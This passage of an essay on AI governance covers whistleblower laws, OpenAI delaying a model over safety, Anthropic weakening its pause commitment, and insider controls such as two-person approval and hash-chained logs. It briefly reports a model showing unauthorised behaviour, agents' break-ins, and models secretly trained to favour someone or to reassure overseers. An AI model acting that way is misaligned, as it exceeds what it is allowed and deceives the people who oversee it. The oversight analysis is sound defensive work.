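| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | Law since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
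| EU code of practice | Follow a detailed method of meeting those duties | Voluntary to sign |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Law, taking effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo yearly audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Use an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Promise |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access comparable to an employee's | Promise, which Anthropic has begun to carry out and OpenAI has carried out in part |

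California's law comes closest to giving the tester what she needs. A large developer must let safety staff anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. The tester can also go to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish her for it.

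The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, not an engineer who merely notices something odd. The danger must also be catastrophic, broadly meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chief executive who secretly trained a model to favour his own business interests might fall below that threshold. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, so it would not cover the kind of conversation that Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs over.

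A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own duties. Legal 500 puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, so the maximum fine equals about 16 minutes of its revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits by employees are probably stronger deterrents.

The European Commission has more power because it can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The code of practice partly resembles Schuett's proposal, since companies that sign it agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk controls work, with support from internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the AI Act and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

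New York's law requires developers to report incidents sooner than California's, which normally gives them 15 days. The Illinois audits will come too late for decisions made in 2026, and a yearly audit is too slow to settle a decision about any single release. It is better suited to finding repeated behavior, such as a manager removing awkward results from four of last year's reports.

### Two decisions in 2026

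#### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

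Under the safety framework OpenAI published in 2025, executives decide on a release after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Jain's remarks do not make clear whether the committee voted on GPT-6.1 Astra or only heard about it. Executives could have changed their minds the following week, subject to the committee's review, and no one outside the company had to approve the decision or had the power to require it.

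The warning reached people who could act on it, and they gave up a product launch because of it. But this was a fairly easy test, because the executives and the safety staff seem to have agreed, and OpenAI was already under pressure over its agents' break-ins. The decision was also easy to reverse, since OpenAI could release the model later with better safeguards. It would be a harder test if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee did not.

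The decision also concerned release to customers rather than use by OpenAI's own staff. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but she described the "extremely high bar" as the one for shipping to users. It is unclear how high the internal bar is or who can stop the company from using a model that fails it. Apollo Research's warning about damage before release applies to this internal use.

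#### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Later versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 also dropped the promise to pause alone when Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

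Kaplan told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because a cautious developer that falls far behind may lose its influence over how the others behave. But the old promise was valuable mainly because it applied when pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic now judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and every other developer can use the same reasoning to keep training.

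Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both founders who run the company, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trust, whose trustees can advise against a change but cannot veto it. Anthropic published the new policy, so anyone could see that it had dropped the promise. It did not need the consent of employees who had joined because of the promise, or of lawmakers who had relied on it.

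At the time of the change, the trust had not yet appointed most of the board. Anthropic says that Narasimhan's appointment gave it a majority, and the anonymous blog Parallax dates that appointment to 14 April, seven weeks after the change. The trust's directors have had the votes to restore the promise since then, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic still won't slow down alone. Either those directors agree with the change or they don't think it is worth contesting, so the founders may not have needed to act before the trust had a majority.

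One vote could restore the wording of the promise, but keeping it may have become more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. During a pause in training, the company could use some of that capacity to serve customers, but it would still have to pay for computers it had ordered expecting to build ever larger models. A later board that wanted to pause might well find this expense a bigger obstacle than the policy.

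A notice period would have made the decision easier to contest. Anthropic could promise to publish any weakening of its safety policy 60 days in advance, along with the trustees' written opinion. California already requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing the safety framework they keep under SB 53. But Anthropic's SB 53 framework is separate from its safety policy, so the requirement may not have applied to the promise to pause.

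### Controls on who can change and use a model

Committees and auditors deal with decisions that somebody writes down. They are less useful against an insider who changes a model at three in the morning, as someone at xAI did in 2025, or an executive who uses the model's strongest capabilities in private.

Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one engineer to change a model alone. Suppose 200 engineers can edit the instructions of a live model, and two of them would misuse that power. Without the rule, either could do the damage alone. With it, the two could still approve each other's changes if engineers choose their own approvers. If the software instead picks the approver at random, a dishonest engineer has a one in 199 chance of getting the other dishonest engineer. The approver should also not report to the person who wants the change, because a junior engineer may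 find it hard to refuse the chief executive.

If the company makes 300 such changes a week and each review takes 20 minutes, reviews take 100 hours a week, or full-time work for two and a half people. Bored reviewers will start approving changes without reading them. Emergencies need an exception, and the safest is to let one person switch a model off or restore an earlier version, while anything new still needs two people to approve it. The two-person rule works better for written instructions than for training, because a reviewer may have to search millions of training examples for a few that teach the model to favour somebody.

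Logs help to reveal what got past the reviewers, provided that executives cannot edit them. A developer can arrange this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text and that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The code for each log entry is calculated from the entry and the previous code together:

*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Every night the company sends the latest code to the board's safety committee and an outside evaluator. Suppose the log has 10,000 entries on Monday night, and on Thursday an aide deletes entry 6,012. Every code from that point on changes, so the code for Monday night no longer matches the one the committee received. The committee learns, without reading any of the log, that someone has altered it.

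The method proves only that nobody changed the log after the code went out. It cannot detect requests that the system never recorded, so an executive with an unlogged copy of the model could avoid it. The log of a chief executive's requests would also contain legal advice, merger plans and personal matters. One compromise is to seal such entries and let the committee open them when two of its members agree, with a record of each opening. The committee could then investigate the chief executive without letting any one director snoop on him.

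A developer can keep its executives from having exclusive access to its best model by also giving access to the safety committee, its auditors and an outside evaluator. But each extra user gives thieves another opportunity, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos through a contractor. A developer can lower this risk by letting overseers use the model on the developer's computers instead of giving them a copy.

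Access is of little use without computing power and people who know what to ask. A committee that can run ten copies of a model for an afternoon will not keep up with executives who run a million all year. Its members also need to know that they have the same model as the executives, not a version trained to reassure them. An evaluator can check this by comparing hashes of the two models' weights, if the company gives her access to the computers that run the executives' version.
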